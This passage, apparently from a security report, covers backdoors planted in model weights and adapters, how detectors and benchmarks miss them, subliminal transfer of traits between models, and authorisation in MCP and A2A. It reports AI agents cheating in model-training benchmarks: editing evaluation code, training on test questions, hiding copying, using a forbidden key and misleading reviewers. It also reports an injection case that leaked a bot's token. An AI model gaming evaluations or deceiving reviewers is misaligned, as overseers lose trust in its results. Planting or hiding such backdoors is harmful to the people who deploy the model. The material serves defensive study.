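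Lazarus did produce commands, but no language model made those edits from a plain request. People turned the agent's idea into a procedure with several hundred steps of gradient training on the chosen neurons. So none of the three studies shows a language model planting a command-running backdoor unaided. Since one language model found the central idea and another can edit weights, it would be unwise to assume that this will stay true.

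Most of the Lazarus figures also come from a test that is easier than a real attack. The researchers gave the model a recorded session and the earlier parts of the command, then checked whether it predicted each next part correctly. In a more realistic test on Nemotron, the model wrote freely and produced the full command in about 99 per cent of sessions with the trigger. Without the trigger, it produced the command in 0.14 per cent of sessions in one set-up and in none in the other. The command in these tests only printed a harmless phrase.

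Agent programs expect commands in different formats, which makes the attack less reliable. One edit of Qwen3.6-27B, tested with three programs, predicted the complete action correctly 26 per cent of the time in the first, 75 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third. The third program's format had not appeared in the edit's training data. In the first program, 88 of the 96 failures contained every part of the command but had mistakes in the surrounding format. A program that tolerated small formatting errors might have run some of them.

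### Why benchmarks miss the edits

A benchmark can reveal a backdoor only if its questions contain the trigger or if the edit has harmed the model's other abilities. The first is very unlikely when the attacker picks a rare trigger. Liu and colleagues tested their edited models on 6,026 multiple-choice questions. If a trigger occurred in one of every million ordinary prompts, the chance that a test of this size would include it even once would be

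1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁶⁰²⁶ ≈ 0.6%

The side effects were also small. The average score on those questions moved by 0.07 percentage points, and scores on tests of mathematics and following instructions fell by no more than 1.7 points on average. One edit changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005 per cent of the model. A quick check against the original can therefore also miss an edit. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used gradients to plant a backdoor in Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-weight model. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position tested.

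Even when a backdoored model scores lower than the original, the difference may be too small to distinguish from chance. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and both backdoored versions solved 37. With one attempt per task, each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 4.5 points is weak evidence of a change. Someone who downloads a modified model may not know what the original would have scored, and the publisher can blame a small drop on compression.

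Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same when errors rise in one category and fall in another. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on ordinary reviews, the edited models' error rate rose by 0.73 points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although more than 40 answers had changed. Reporting errors separately for positive and negative reviews would reveal the shift, but an auditor would have to know which categories to separate.

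Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence, but explains that a backdoored model has learned its behaviour and executes no malicious code. Scanning can therefore find a program hidden in a model file, but not a backdoor in the weights. More safety training doesn't reliably remove these backdoors either, since earlier research found that they could survive it.

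### Looking for unusual weights

Lazarus edits leave traces because neurons that must override a model's normal output tend to have unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that measures five such irregularities in a model's last layer. They chose three based on their knowledge of the attack and two based on a language model's analysis. The detector doesn't need a clean copy of the model for comparison.

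The researchers fitted the detector on 151 of 217 checkpoints (114 edited and 103 unedited) and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 per cent) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7 per cent). With so few unedited checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent. All the edited checkpoints were made by applying Lazarus to three base models, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector recognises backdoors in general. The researchers also didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

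Backdoored checkpoints are presumably rare, so false alarms matter here as they did for altered caches. Assume that 10 of 10,000 checkpoints in a repository have been edited and that the measured rates hold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 969 | 9,021 | 9,990 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged checkpoints would have been edited. For half of them to have been edited, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. Researchers would need to test more than 3,000 clean checkpoints without a false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low.

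A second check could shorten the list. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspect all 217 checkpoints, spending up to two hours on each. Astra flagged 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints and one of the 103 clean ones. It gave no verdict on the rest, so it could not be used to clear checkpoints. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints but also 47 of the edited ones.

If Astra inspected the 978 flagged checkpoints, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would correctly identify about 7 edited checkpoints and mislabel about 9 clean ones as edited. A person could then investigate those 16 cases. But Astra's inspections could take nearly 2,000 hours of model time, and one false positive among 103 checkpoints is too little evidence to establish its error rate.

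Tanveer's scanner instead searches for inputs that make a model write action requests, such as a request to start a program. It labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious too. A repository could use the "backdoored" label to decide which models to investigate first, but it couldn't use the scanner to approve models. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

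Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report 100 per cent accuracy on their own test adapters, but that result does not show how a detector would handle an unfamiliar kind of edit.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its declared base

Most modified models come with the name of the model they started from. If that base is public, an auditor can look at what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways to do this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Some methods subtract one model's weights from the other's, and others compare the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text. The software then turns each difference into a ranked list of words. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

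The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, so a real auditor would have a harder task.

An attacker can defeat each type of comparison. Comparing outputs or activations works only if the backdoor leaves some trace on ordinary text, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave like their base whenever the trigger was absent. The best weight comparison still worked in most of these cases, but weight comparisons failed when the researchers reordered a network's internal units. Reordering doesn't change what the model computes, but the weights no longer line up with those of the base. No single method withstood both evasions, so an auditor should use more than one.

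A comparison can also mistake harmless training for a backdoor. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In Tanveer's tests, a rule for detecting unusual weight changes flagged a harmless retrained model as well as two backdoored ones.

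A direct edit is easier to find when little else in the model has changed. If the attacker only edits an original release, nearly every weight still matches the public copy, and even 6,144 changed weights are easy to find. Retraining the model before the edit makes the edit harder to find. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, harmless training on news articles changed more than 99.99 per cent of Qwen's weights, and Astra's later edit changed 0.02 per cent. An auditor who could compare the model only with the original release would find that almost every weight had changed.

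Zeng and colleagues advise auditors to look for a few neurons that have changed a lot, because ordinary retraining changes many weights slightly. This makes sense for Lazarus, but in 17 of Liu and colleagues' 18 sessions the editor spread its change across a whole weight matrix. In some cases the change was only about 0.3 per cent of the matrix's overall size. Comparing a model with its base also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base, and the result is unreliable if the publisher has named the wrong base.

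### What a signature proves

A digital signature works like the authentication tag for caches, except that the publisher signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone edits the checkpoint after it is signed, the check fails. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, signs a file's digest and records the signer's identity in a log.

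A signature can't reveal changes made before signing. If an employee alters the weights before release, the company will sign the altered version, and an attacker who publishes a backdoored model under their own name can give it a valid signature. A signature is also useless if nobody checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators have to set up the check themselves when their servers download a model.

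The signature must also cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack involving the templates and settings distributed with a model. Publishers often sign only the weights, so an attacker can change these other files without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent that attack.

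Many users run a quantised copy of a model instead of the signed weights. A quantised copy stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and a third party has usually made it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy came from the stated original by repeating the conversion and checking that the result was identical. Of 198 popular repositories on Hugging Face, none recorded all the information needed to do this. The file format has no place to record the software environment used for the conversion, although small differences in that environment can change the result.

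This seems fixable. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing pieces of information for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a software setting that produced identical files on all the systems they tested, with almost no loss of quality. An approximate match would not be enough, because harmless differences between environments could hide changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, and Astra's edit of the news classifier changed only about 0.02 per cent. Even an exact match proves only that the copy is faithful, so any backdoor in the original would also be in the copy.

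### Provenance records

A provenance record describes how a model was made, including its base model, later training and the tools used. An auditor can use it to work out which base to compare the model with and whom to ask about a suspicious change. But the record is only as reliable as the person or system that writes it. Zeng and colleagues note that provenance shows who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe.

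Existing records also omit how a file was distributed. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which repository distributed it. SLSA, a standard for documenting how software was built, covers the source and the build environment but not the route from there to the user. This gap matters more when a user has to decide which of many signed copies to trust than when the user checks a signature from a known publisher, because a changed file fails that check wherever it came from.

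### Limiting what a backdoored agent can do

Because each of these checks can miss a backdoor, Zeng and colleagues recommend giving an agent access to passwords, sensitive files and production systems only when it needs them. They also advise logging agents' actions and requiring approval for consequential ones. These limits work whether or not anyone has found the backdoor, because a hidden command can't use a password that the agent can't access.

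Permissions do little against a backdoor that changes only what a model writes. In the coding example, a subagent that can't run commands could still recommend the attacker's package to the coordinator. The review classifiers caused harm by choosing a wrong label, which their permissions allowed. Approval helps only if the reviewer can recognise the harmful action, and a line of code with a subtle security flaw may look like ordinary work.

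Once an operator suspects that a checkpoint has a backdoor, replacing it with a trusted one removes the backdoor from the weights completely. But the operator would still have to review the code, files and notes that the agent produced while the backdoored checkpoint was in use.

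## What passes from one model to another through training?

Direct edits to weights are still rare. Most changes to weights come from training, and other models increasingly take part in it. A model can write training examples for another model, and an agent can design and run the training. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, can turn text into an adapter.

In the coding example, the company might have an agent train the next version of its subagent on answers from the current version. A hidden trait of the current version, or the effects of a shortcut the agent took, could then persist in the new weights after both had stopped running.

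### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, through its standing instructions or through training.
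2. The teacher produces unrelated material, for example by continuing lists of numbers.
3. Software removes any output that refers to the trait.
4. A student, which starts from the same model as the teacher but without the trait, trains on what remains.
5. A control student trains on output from a model without the trait.

Both students then answer neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is. Cloud and colleagues found that students picked up animal preferences and misaligned behaviour, and that traits could pass through code and written-out reasoning as well as through numbers.

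van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. In their most striking case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers about politicians, and the student of a teacher primed to favour him did so in about 78 per cent. Inspecting the data would hardly have helped. A statistical classifier that tried to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from the control's scored 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

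### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about a single small step of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the core of the argument. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ_T. On the unrelated data, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one gradient step towards matching those outputs, its own change is

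Δ_S = η · JᵀJΔ_T

where η is the step size. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

The result is positive whenever the teacher's change affects its outputs on the data at all, whatever the data are about, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction.

Suppose a model's output on the training data is the sum of its two weights. The teacher acquired its trait when its first weight rose by 0.1, which raised its output by 0.1. A student with η = 0.5 raises both weights by 0.05. Its output now matches the teacher's exactly, and its first weight has undergone half of the change that produced the trait.

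This guarantee covers only the first step. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) adds that the student must start close enough to the teacher, because in a model that started elsewhere, the same outputs would correspond to different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses this to explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, even though a person would see little difference.

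In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. They also discuss phantom transfer, a related effect in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers. The preference can pass between models more readily this way, apparently because the filtered answers still contain faint traces of it that a careful reader can often find.

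### How dependable is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the text around the question. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9 per cent when it had no system prompt.

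That makes the channel unreliable for an attacker, but it can also make the trait harder for an auditor to detect. A trait that appears only under the instructions used in training behaves much like a backdoor with a trigger, so a test under different instructions could miss it.

Feng and colleagues dispute part of this account. Nief and colleagues had found that transfer peaked at a middle adapter rank, but when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student trained with a rank-1 adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction, named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. The 87 per cent is close to a worst case, since Feng and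 colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer.

Training all the weights doesn't reliably prevent transfer either. According to Feng and colleagues, a model trained this way needs orders of magnitude more data to pick up the trait than one trained with a rank-2 adapter, but a developer who trains on millions of machine-written examples may supply that much. Developers who are short of computing power usually train adapters instead. Transfer also depends on the model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, and they don't know why.

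### Backdoors and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to those that worry security researchers than a harmless fondness for cats. In one experiment they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student trained on number lists that contained no names or French, but still answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

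In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that a player could win only by tampering with it. A student trained on numbers that this teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers did so in at most 7.3 per cent.

Along with the list of numbers, these students received the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely choices for each token. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. A company that trains on text from someone else's model often won't have these probabilities. However, training on only the text of a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

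An attacker could in principle pass on a backdoor through data that contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The experiments show partial transfer from teacher models that the researchers had altered on purpose, but they don't show anyone doing this to a real product. Companies come closest to the conditions in which transfer works when they train a model on output from an earlier version of the same model.

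### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench*, introduced by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues in March 2026, tests whether an agent can turn a raw language model into a useful one. The best agent, Claude Code running on Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. Versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1 per cent. Much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models to follow the answer format, since the raw models reached 18.1 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples. On narrow tasks, agents could do better than the developers. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version. Newer agents would probably score higher.

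In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a task closer to safety work, which was to train small models to avoid one of ten faults, including deception, obeying injected instructions and revealing private information. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. After training on them, the checkpoint scored 65 per cent on automated audits of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but the audits covered only those ten faults.

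The two studies gave their agents different powers:

| | Rank and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | One data-centre chip for 10 hours | One data-centre chip for about 30 minutes per method |
| Internet access | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of data | Anything except test data | No test data and no output from a stronger model |
| Scoring | The agent could run the scoring program itself | A separate evaluator scored the finished model |
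| Enforcing the rules | A model judged each run afterwards | A model approved the code first, and another check followed |

### Recorded cheating

Agents cheated in both studies without anyone prompting them to. In early runs of PostTrainBench, one agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its scores, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it was given. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of planted shortcuts, observes that some of PostTrainBench's rules are so specific that they look like patches.

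The new rules didn't end the cheating. A later audit flagged 23 runs, mostly for training on test questions. Twelve of them were among Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to see. Another agent noted early in its run that it was not allowed to use an access key to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it used the key for that purpose. The rule was probably no longer in its context by then.

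Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods involved more than one kind of cheating. Only resubmission worked, and none of the cheating methods were among the reported results.

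The lower rate doesn't prove that the stricter controls deterred cheating, because the tasks, models and definitions also differed. The final check may also have missed cases. It ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

All the recorded violations served to raise a score. Neither study reports an agent that hid a backdoor in the model it was training, but an agent with these powers could attempt it if an attacker hijacked it through a web page it read while looking for data. Removing internet access is one precaution, and it may reduce performance very little. Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they did this in a test on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), although this was a single run.

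### Why adapters spread easily

An adapter is small enough to share casually. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it needs only

2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers

or 0.8 per cent as many. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, point out that well-known companies release most large base models, while individual developers publish most adapters. No authority vets them, and users often can't inspect the training data. An attacker can therefore republish a popular adapter with a backdoor added.

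Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested an adapter that many security-conscious developers might want, one that turns a small Qwen model into a filter for labelling prompts as harmless or as injection attempts. With 25 poisoned training examples, about 4 per cent of the data, the filter labelled every injection containing the trigger as harmless. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95 per cent. With ten poisoned examples, the attack almost never worked. On a larger Qwen model, about 15 were enough for near-certain success.

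### Finding a poisoned adapter

Lelle tried two kinds of detector, one that runs the adapter on a set of test phrases and one that examines only the adapter's weights. Scores use the same scale as before, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect.

| Detector | Conditions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test phrases | Some phrases resemble the trigger | 1.00 |
| Test phrases | No phrase resembles the trigger | About 0.92 |
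| Weights only | Small Qwen model | 1.00 |
| Weights only | Larger Qwen model | 0.65 |

In the second row, the detector caught 83 to 87 per cent of poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The false-alarm rate for the larger model is rough, because its test set had only four clean adapters. The weight detector also needed a new threshold for each adapter rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

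Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also used only weights. Their detector looks at how an adapter changes four attention matrices in one layer. Among other things, it measures how much of the change lies in its strongest direction:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

The σs are the sizes of the change in each of its r independent directions, largest first. Poisoned adapters tended to have a higher E, presumably because "when you see the trigger, do this" is a simple rule. The detector made no errors, but it was tested on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, so its true error rate within a family could still be as high as about 6 per cent on either clean or poisoned adapters.

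These results assume a non-adaptive attacker, who doesn't try to evade the detector. The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measures only attention matrices, so it might also miss backdoors stored elsewhere. Lelle traced his backdoor mainly to the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that follows attention.

### How a hypernetwork turns text into weights

Ordinary training takes many steps to produce an adapter. A trained hypernetwork can do it in one pass. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, built hypernetworks with 167 million to 2.8 billion weights that read facts written as sentences and output a LoRA adapter for a separate language model:

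W′ = W + B(F)·A(F)

W is one of the target model's weight matrices, F is the set of facts, and A and B are two small matrices that the hypernetwork produces from F. During training, the hypernetwork receives one fact that helps answer a question, mixed with irrelevant ones. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork, to make the target model answer correctly with the adapter attached.

A hypernetwork could let a web page change a model's weights. If the coding assistant used one to learn a project's documentation, a planted sentence recommending the attacker's package could end up in the adapter. The sentence would not appear in later prompts, where a filter or a person might notice it. The training task described above doesn't reward the hypernetwork for doubting facts, so it might well pass on false claims. It is less clear whether it would also pass on instructions, since it learned from facts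 about people, places and things.

Dhankhar and colleagues measured accuracy and the effect of size, not security. An operator should therefore treat a hypernetwork's resistance to hostile text as unproven. The operator should also keep the source text with every adapter the hypernetwork generates, because a bad adapter is easy to discard if someone knows which text produced it.

### Checking data, models and the agents that train them

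A provenance record for training data should name the model that wrote each example and that model's base. This matters for subliminal learning because the text may show no sign of the trait being passed on. If teacher and student share a base, the developer can test the teacher more thoroughly or choose an unrelated one. Developers can't use the record to find a trait that nobody has noticed in the teacher. The record is also relevant to automated training, since 74 per cent of the methods in Chen and colleagues' study used text from the target model itself.

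Filtering may improve, since *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks subliminal traits without harming the student model's performance. The traits were animal preferences, so it is unclear whether the method would stop a backdoor.

A held-out evaluation uses questions that neither the trainer nor its agent has seen. It can expose a model that learned the test instead of the skill, but like any other benchmark, it can miss behaviour that only rare triggers cause. The results also depend on which questions are asked. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but brought up the teacher's animal when asked for a story. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often rise more than the teacher's own, so an auditor who tests only for the suspected trait may miss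 the traits that changed most. Auditors should include open-ended tasks and the standing instructions that the model had in training.

The agent that trains a model should not decide whether to release it. Chen and colleagues' system shows how to enforce part of this rule. Each approval covered one exact version of the code, any edit cancelled it, and the evaluator would not score unapproved methods. The system used the operating system to block access to the held-out data rather than relying on an instruction. In PostTrainBench, by contrast, agents could access the scoring program and its access key, and some misused them.

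For a model released as a product, the operator could also have a separate system run the approved code on the approved data. The agent would then never handle the weights that customers receive, so it couldn't replace or edit them after approval. A harmful training example that passed review would still affect the model.

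## How can an agent decide whose request to carry out?

Suppose the coding assistant's coordinator receives a message asking it to install a package on the company's build server. Before it complies, its software should establish who sent the message, on whose behalf, what the sender is allowed to request, and whether the content is safe. In Google's ADK repository, the software correctly identified the account that posted a comment but did not detect that a stranger had prompted it.

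Three common checks each help with a different part of this decision. A signature shows which key signed a message. An access token is data that a service issues to a program, usually after a user agrees, for the program to present with each request. A content check uses a filter or a second model to look for harmful instructions.

| Question | Signature | Access token | Content check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
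| Who sent the request? | Identifies the key | Identifies the program that received the token | No answer |
| On whose behalf? | Only if the signed data name the user | Only if the token names the user | No answer |
| What may the sender ask for? | No answer | Lists the permissions, called scopes | No answer |
| Is the content safe? | No answer | No answer | An estimate, which can be wrong |

Even a valid signature could come from a thief who has the intended agent's key, or from the intended agent after a web page has fooled it. Bearer tokens, the most common kind of token, work for anyone who has a copy, which is why it mattered that Lisichkin could get the ADK bot's token sent to an outside server.

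### Access tokens in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (2025) gained a full authorisation framework in its revision of 26 March. The framework builds on OAuth, the standard behind the pages on which people allow one application to use their account with another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, describes the current procedure:

1. The coordinator's software calls a tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply leads the software to an authorisation server. The reply should also list the permissions the call requires.
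2. The software opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. Its request names the tool server and the permissions it wants.
3. The user agrees, and the authorisation server issues a token for that tool server.
4. The software attaches the token to every request. The tool server checks that it is the token's intended recipient and that the token covers the operation.

The recipient check matters because an agent may use many servers, some run by strangers. If a stranger's documentation server received a token that the company's code server also accepted, it could use the token to pose as the coordinator to the code server. Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to name the intended server when they request a token. A server must reject tokens meant for anyone else and may not pass the tokens it receives to another service.

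However, a server doesn't have to support authorisation. If it does, and clients reach it over the web, it should follow the procedure above. A local server that exchanges data directly with the agent's program should instead take its credentials from its environment. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) cites a survey in which Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55 per cent of 7,973 live remote servers, or about 3,200, exposed tools without authentication. The figure doesn't measure how many of these servers were dangerous, since one that offers public weather data, for example, may not need to know who is asking.

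The rules for obtaining extra permissions also tend to make tokens broader over time. When a token doesn't cover an operation, the client should request a new one that includes both the missing permissions and all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. A coordinator that reads a repository in the morning and edits it at noon may still hold a token that allows both in the evening, so a planted instruction can do more harm then than it could have in the morning.

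According to the change list for the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should now identify themselves on each request. This is useful in a log, but without a token, a self-reported name does not prove who the client is.

### Agent Cards and paused tasks in A2A

The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) connects agents from different organisations. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Version 1.0 appeared in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May.

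Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that accepts tasks publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. The publisher may sign the card. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, the signature stays with the card when it is stored or passed through a registry, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only in transit.

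A client that checks the signature also has to decide which keys to trust. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a check in which the client fetches the key from an address in the signature. If the client accepted any address, an attacker could sign a false card and point to their own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that operators have to maintain the list of trusted keys themselves. A correctly signed card could still carry an attack in its skill descriptions, which the coordinator's model may read when it chooses an agent.

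The early A2A Protocol specification required a server to authenticate every request using the methods listed in its Agent Card. Clients obtain the credentials outside the protocol. Version 1.0 requires a permission check on every task operation, so that one customer can't view or cancel another's tasks, but the deployer decides what the permissions are.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, describes what happens when an agent lacks a permission partway through a task. In the coding example, the subagent can pause its task and ask for authorisation. The coordinator can then pause its own task, and the request eventually reaches the user. A2A doesn't define what the user's approval covers, how long it lasts or how the user can withdraw it. The working draft of the next version only rules out some assumptions.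 For example, a pause doesn't itself authorise anything, and an approval doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task.

An A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants. An MCP request names a tool, so a program can look the name up in a list of permitted tools. An A2A message may contain only a sentence such as "Fix the build", and the receiving agent has to work out what that involves. AGNTCY suggests an optional field in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow what the sender may do, since otherwise an attacker could claim a permission by writing it in the field.

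| Status | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | A2A 1.0, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required | If the server supports authorisation over the web: a token with every request, and a check that the token is for this server | Authentication of callers and a permission check on every task operation |
| Recommended or optional | Authorisation itself, and clients identifying themselves | Signed Agent Cards, and a list of the permissions each skill needs |
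| Left to the deployer | How the authorisation server works | The permission rules, and the scope, duration and withdrawal of an approval |

### Permissions along a delegation chain

When a user delegates to a coordinator, which delegates to a subagent, each has its own permissions. A cautious rule lets each step use only the permissions that every earlier party also holds. If P₀ is the user's set of permissions, P₁ the coordinator's and so on, the authority at step n is the intersection

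Aₙ = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Another agent in the chain can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The following permissions are invented:

| Permission | User | Coordinator | Subagent | All three | At least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the project's code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the project's code | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
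| Read the customer database | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Install packages on the build server | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Post on the public issue tracker | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Under this rule, the subagent can read code and fetch pages. The coordinator can also edit code, but it can't install packages for this user, even though its own account allows it. The rule removes the confused deputy's main weakness, which is that it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

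If the parties simply trust one another, an attacker who controls the subagent can use up to all six of their permissions, because the coordinator installs whatever the subagent recommends and the user approves whatever the coordinator proposes. The attacker can also use combinations of permissions that no single party holds, for example by having the user's session read customer records and the subagent post them in public.

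The intersection rule would stop a company's coordinator from installing vetted packages for people who can't install packages themselves, even if the company wants it to. The company could solve this by giving those users a narrower permission to install packages only from an approved list. The two permissions that remain in the table still carry risk, because a subagent can leak code by including it in the address of a page it fetches.

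A more serious problem is that the intersection limits requests that go down the chain, while the attack in the coding example comes back up it in the subagent's summary. The coordinator acts on that summary with the authority the user gave it, so if the user may install packages, the check passes. To prevent this, the software would have to treat whoever influenced the result as another party to the action. Counting the subagent would leave only permission to read and fetch. Counting whoever wrote the web page, who has no permissions, would leave none, and the coordinator couldn't even use the page to fix the bug.

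Neither MCP nor A2A computes the intersection of the parties' permissions. An MCP server must not forward the token it received, so the next step needs its own token, which records the earlier parties only if the authorisation server includes them. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* advises deployers not to assume that A2A passes on a user's permissions.

AGNTCY has published an example of a token that would carry the whole chain. It lists the user, both agents, the task, one permitted action and the system it applies to. The token expires after a set time, and the sender must prove it holds a particular key, so a stolen copy would be useless without that key. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. Its current software lets administrators specify which tools an agent may call and which calls need a person's approval, but an agent's permissions are the same for every task.

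### OWASP, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of ten risks for applications built on agents (OWASP, 2025). The seventh, ASI07, is insecure communication between agents. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide*, it covers missing encryption, missing authentication and a lack of "semantic validation", meaning a check on what a message asks for. OWASP therefore includes harmful messages in this risk even when they are properly authenticated. A separate entry, ASI03, covers inherited and delegated permissions.

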